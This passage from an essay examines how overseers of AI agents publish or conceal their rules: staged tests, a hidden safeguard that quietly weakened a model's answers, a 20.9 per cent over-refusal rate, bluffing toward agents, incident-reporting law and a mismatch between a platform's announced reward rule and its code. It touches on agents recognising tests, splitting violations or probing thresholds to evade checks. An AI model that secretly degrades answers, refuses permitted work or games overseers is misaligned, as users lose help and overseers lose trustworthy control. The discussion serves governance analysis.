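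This applies to checks that look different from ordinary work, such as staged scenarios. If the overseer lets the agent do its real job and decides afterwards which logs to open, the agent has no test to recognise. Such audits can't fully replace staged tests, because an overseer wants to know how an agent would behave in a disaster before one happens. But evidence about everyday conduct should come from real work where possible.

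An agent's suspicion that someone may be checking its work can also be useful to an overseer, if the agent has that suspicion during real jobs. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, as cheema quotes it, covers the reverse case, calling it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real" even when the model thinks it is in a test.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. A backstop protects less when agents doubt it, and a sanction can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Secrecy can also harm people who have done nothing wrong, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

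On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests for help building frontier language models, because it was worried about speeding up other developers of powerful AI. Under the original wording, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguard would "limit Claude's effectiveness" on such requests without notifying users. Anthropic had therefore published the rule and roughly what triggered it, but hid each use of the rule.

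Anthropic reversed the policy two days later, after an outcry. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower, with very few false positives, which would let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic now thought this was "the wrong tradeoff".

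The reasoning follows from the limits of Kerckhoffs's principle and is sound, but it leaves out the effect on users whose answers the safeguard never weakened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safeguard weakens 1 answer in 1,000 and that another 50 in 1,000 are weak for ordinary reasons. Only 1 in 51 weak answers is then deliberate, but a user who gets one can't tell whether it was.

Visibility has a drawback too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, updated after the change, says that the company put robustness and coverage first to launch quickly and would improve precision later, which means the classifiers also stop some harmless requests. On one coding benchmark, 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials triggered a safety refusal, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, finished the task. Because the switch to Opus 4.8 was visible, Anthropic could report this figure and readers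 could allow for it.

A notice also has to appear where people will look. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so outside evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had just tested.

For a firm that runs an agent, the lack of a notice can be more serious. If an overseer halts a shop's purchasing agent by mistake and gives no reason, the shop can't correct the agent or appeal, and the overseer never learns of its error. Anthropic's interface for developers now returns a category with each refusal, which is a sensible compromise because developers learn the kind of problem but not the score. Still, every explanation also helps anyone who is testing the overseer to work out its rules. An overseer that worries about this could tell the agent only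 that it has to stop, and send the details to a named person at the firm a few days later.

### Honesty towards AI systems

Keeping a rule secret is different from lying about it. Police deceive nobody by withholding the location of tonight's checkpoint, but an overseer that announces checks it never makes is bluffing. A bluff takes little effort and may work for a while. If it is exposed, however, reports of it become training data for later models, which may then treat other announcements as less credible. Overseers would then need larger threats and rewards to get the same effect.

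Credibility matters most to anyone who hopes to offer AI systems something in return for cooperation. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith says that people making such an offer must both ensure that they will keep it and give the AI enough evidence that they will. Carlsmith is more hopeful about making short-term rewards credible than long-term ones, and expects an AI's skill at weighing evidence to help it recognize a true promise. The same skill would help it detect a false one, so overseers gain more from honesty and less from bluffing when their agents are capable than when they are simple.

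One reply to the case against deceiving agents is that a lie wrongs only a being whose interests count, and nobody knows whether AI systems are such beings. But this doesn't answer the argument from consequences, since an agent doesn't have to be conscious to discount a promise. Another reply is that some tests require deception. An overseer that wants to know whether an agent would steal money has to let it believe the money is real. This seems right, and it means an overseer can't promise never to deceive. A third is that agents may distrust people in general rather than particular overseers, in which case one honest overseer gains little while others bluff.

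An overseer could publicly admit that it sometimes stages scenarios, but keep a separate channel for promises and never stage anything there. Agents would need a way to verify that a promise came from the overseer, because otherwise anyone who could write a prompt could fake one. They would also need a record of the promises the overseer had kept. Neither exists yet on any significant scale, so it's hard to say how much the channel would achieve.

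An overseer can also tell the agent about a rule without telling the public. While developing the hidden safeguard, Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about it and interviewed them, but it did not consult users. The system card reports that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model, raised various concerns, that the company had resolved the central ones by launch, and that the model preferred the later, visible version of the safeguard. Training shapes a model's stated preferences, so they are weak evidence of anything deeper, but consulting the model took little effort.

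### What the law requires

Current AI laws deal more with what developers must tell the authorities than with what an overseer must tell agents or the firms that run them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examine the triggers for incident reports in California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and in the EU's AI Act, which are public because they are law. SB 53's thresholds include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. A breach that did documented psychological harm to 10,000 users could fall below both, and because the law applies to single incidents, many small ones never add up to a reportable one. Gomez and colleagues point to EU rules for financial firms that combine incidents with the same cause. An overseer that must publish its triggers can use the same method against agents that split one large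 violation into many small ones.

SB 53 also makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them redact details to protect trade secrets and security. This is similar to publishing a rule while keeping secret how its detector works.

The law gives less help to firms whose agents an overseer halts. The EU AI Act divides duties among the company that makes the model, the one that builds the system and the one that uses it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the gaps in what these companies know about one another. Most of the Act's duties cover only high-risk systems. Many agents fall outside that category, and the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The EU's Digital Services Act helps more in some cases. It generally requires an online platform that suspends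 a user for unlawful content or for breaking its terms to give reasons, including whether software made the decision. A suspended seller can therefore get an explanation but has no right under this rule to see the classifier or its threshold.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from the law on people who act for others and doubts that its usual tools of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents, whose decisions are fast and hard to interpret. Kolt therefore wants new infrastructure to make agents visible and to settle who is liable for them. Secret rules would complicate liability, because a court deciding whether a firm supervised its agent properly will want to know what the overseer had told the firm to prevent.

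The public also has a claim to information, since it is harmed if an overseer is careless or favours some firms. An overseer can meet much of this claim by publishing annual totals, such as how many agents it halted, how many firms appealed and how often it turned out to be wrong. These totals would hardly help an agent find a threshold.

### The announced rule and the rule in the code

All of this assumes that the overseer applies the rule it publishes, which apparently didn't happen on AITRAP. On 21 October 2026 the platform announced a tenfold reward for continuing a chain of reasoning at a depth of four steps or more. According to Lei and Lei's reconstruction of the code, a step that would normally earn 100 credits earned 285, and 5 of those existed only on paper. The bonus had been active for at least 40 hours before the announcement.

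The most important of four other conditions was that the bonus went only to the first agent to continue a step, and only if a different agent had written that step. An agent that took the announcement at face value might have built a deep chain by itself. It would have earned no bonus, and each time it continued its own step, it would have prevented other agents from earning the bonus on that step.

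The study covers nine days on one platform, which the study's first author created and runs. Lei and Lei leave nine explanations open, from a coding error to a deliberate choice. One of them, a difference in accounting, looks plausible. The code calculates the bonus from a base of 20 credits, and the base plus the 180-credit bonus is 200, ten times the base, so the announced figure may have been correct under a calculation that agents couldn't see.

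Even an unintentional mismatch between the published rule and the enforced one favours agents that test the rule over agents that rely on the published version. Suppose a marketplace announces that it caps prices when margins are 20 per cent above normal, but its software calculates the normal margin differently and acts only at 23 per cent. Sellers that trust the announcement stop at 20 per cent, while those that experiment discover that they can go higher and conclude that the overseer's statements are unreliable.

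An overseer can guard against this by publishing example cases and their expected outcomes along with the rule, and having an auditor run the cases through the live software after every update. The auditor can also hold a sealed copy of the secret parts, as with the list of random draws.

An overseer should also date each version of its rule. Anthropic's system card has a changelog that records the switch from the hidden safeguard to the visible one. Both versions date from June 2026, the last month covered by Fable 5.1's training data, so the model might have learned either version or neither. An overseer that wants agents to act on its current rule has to give them that rule when they start work.
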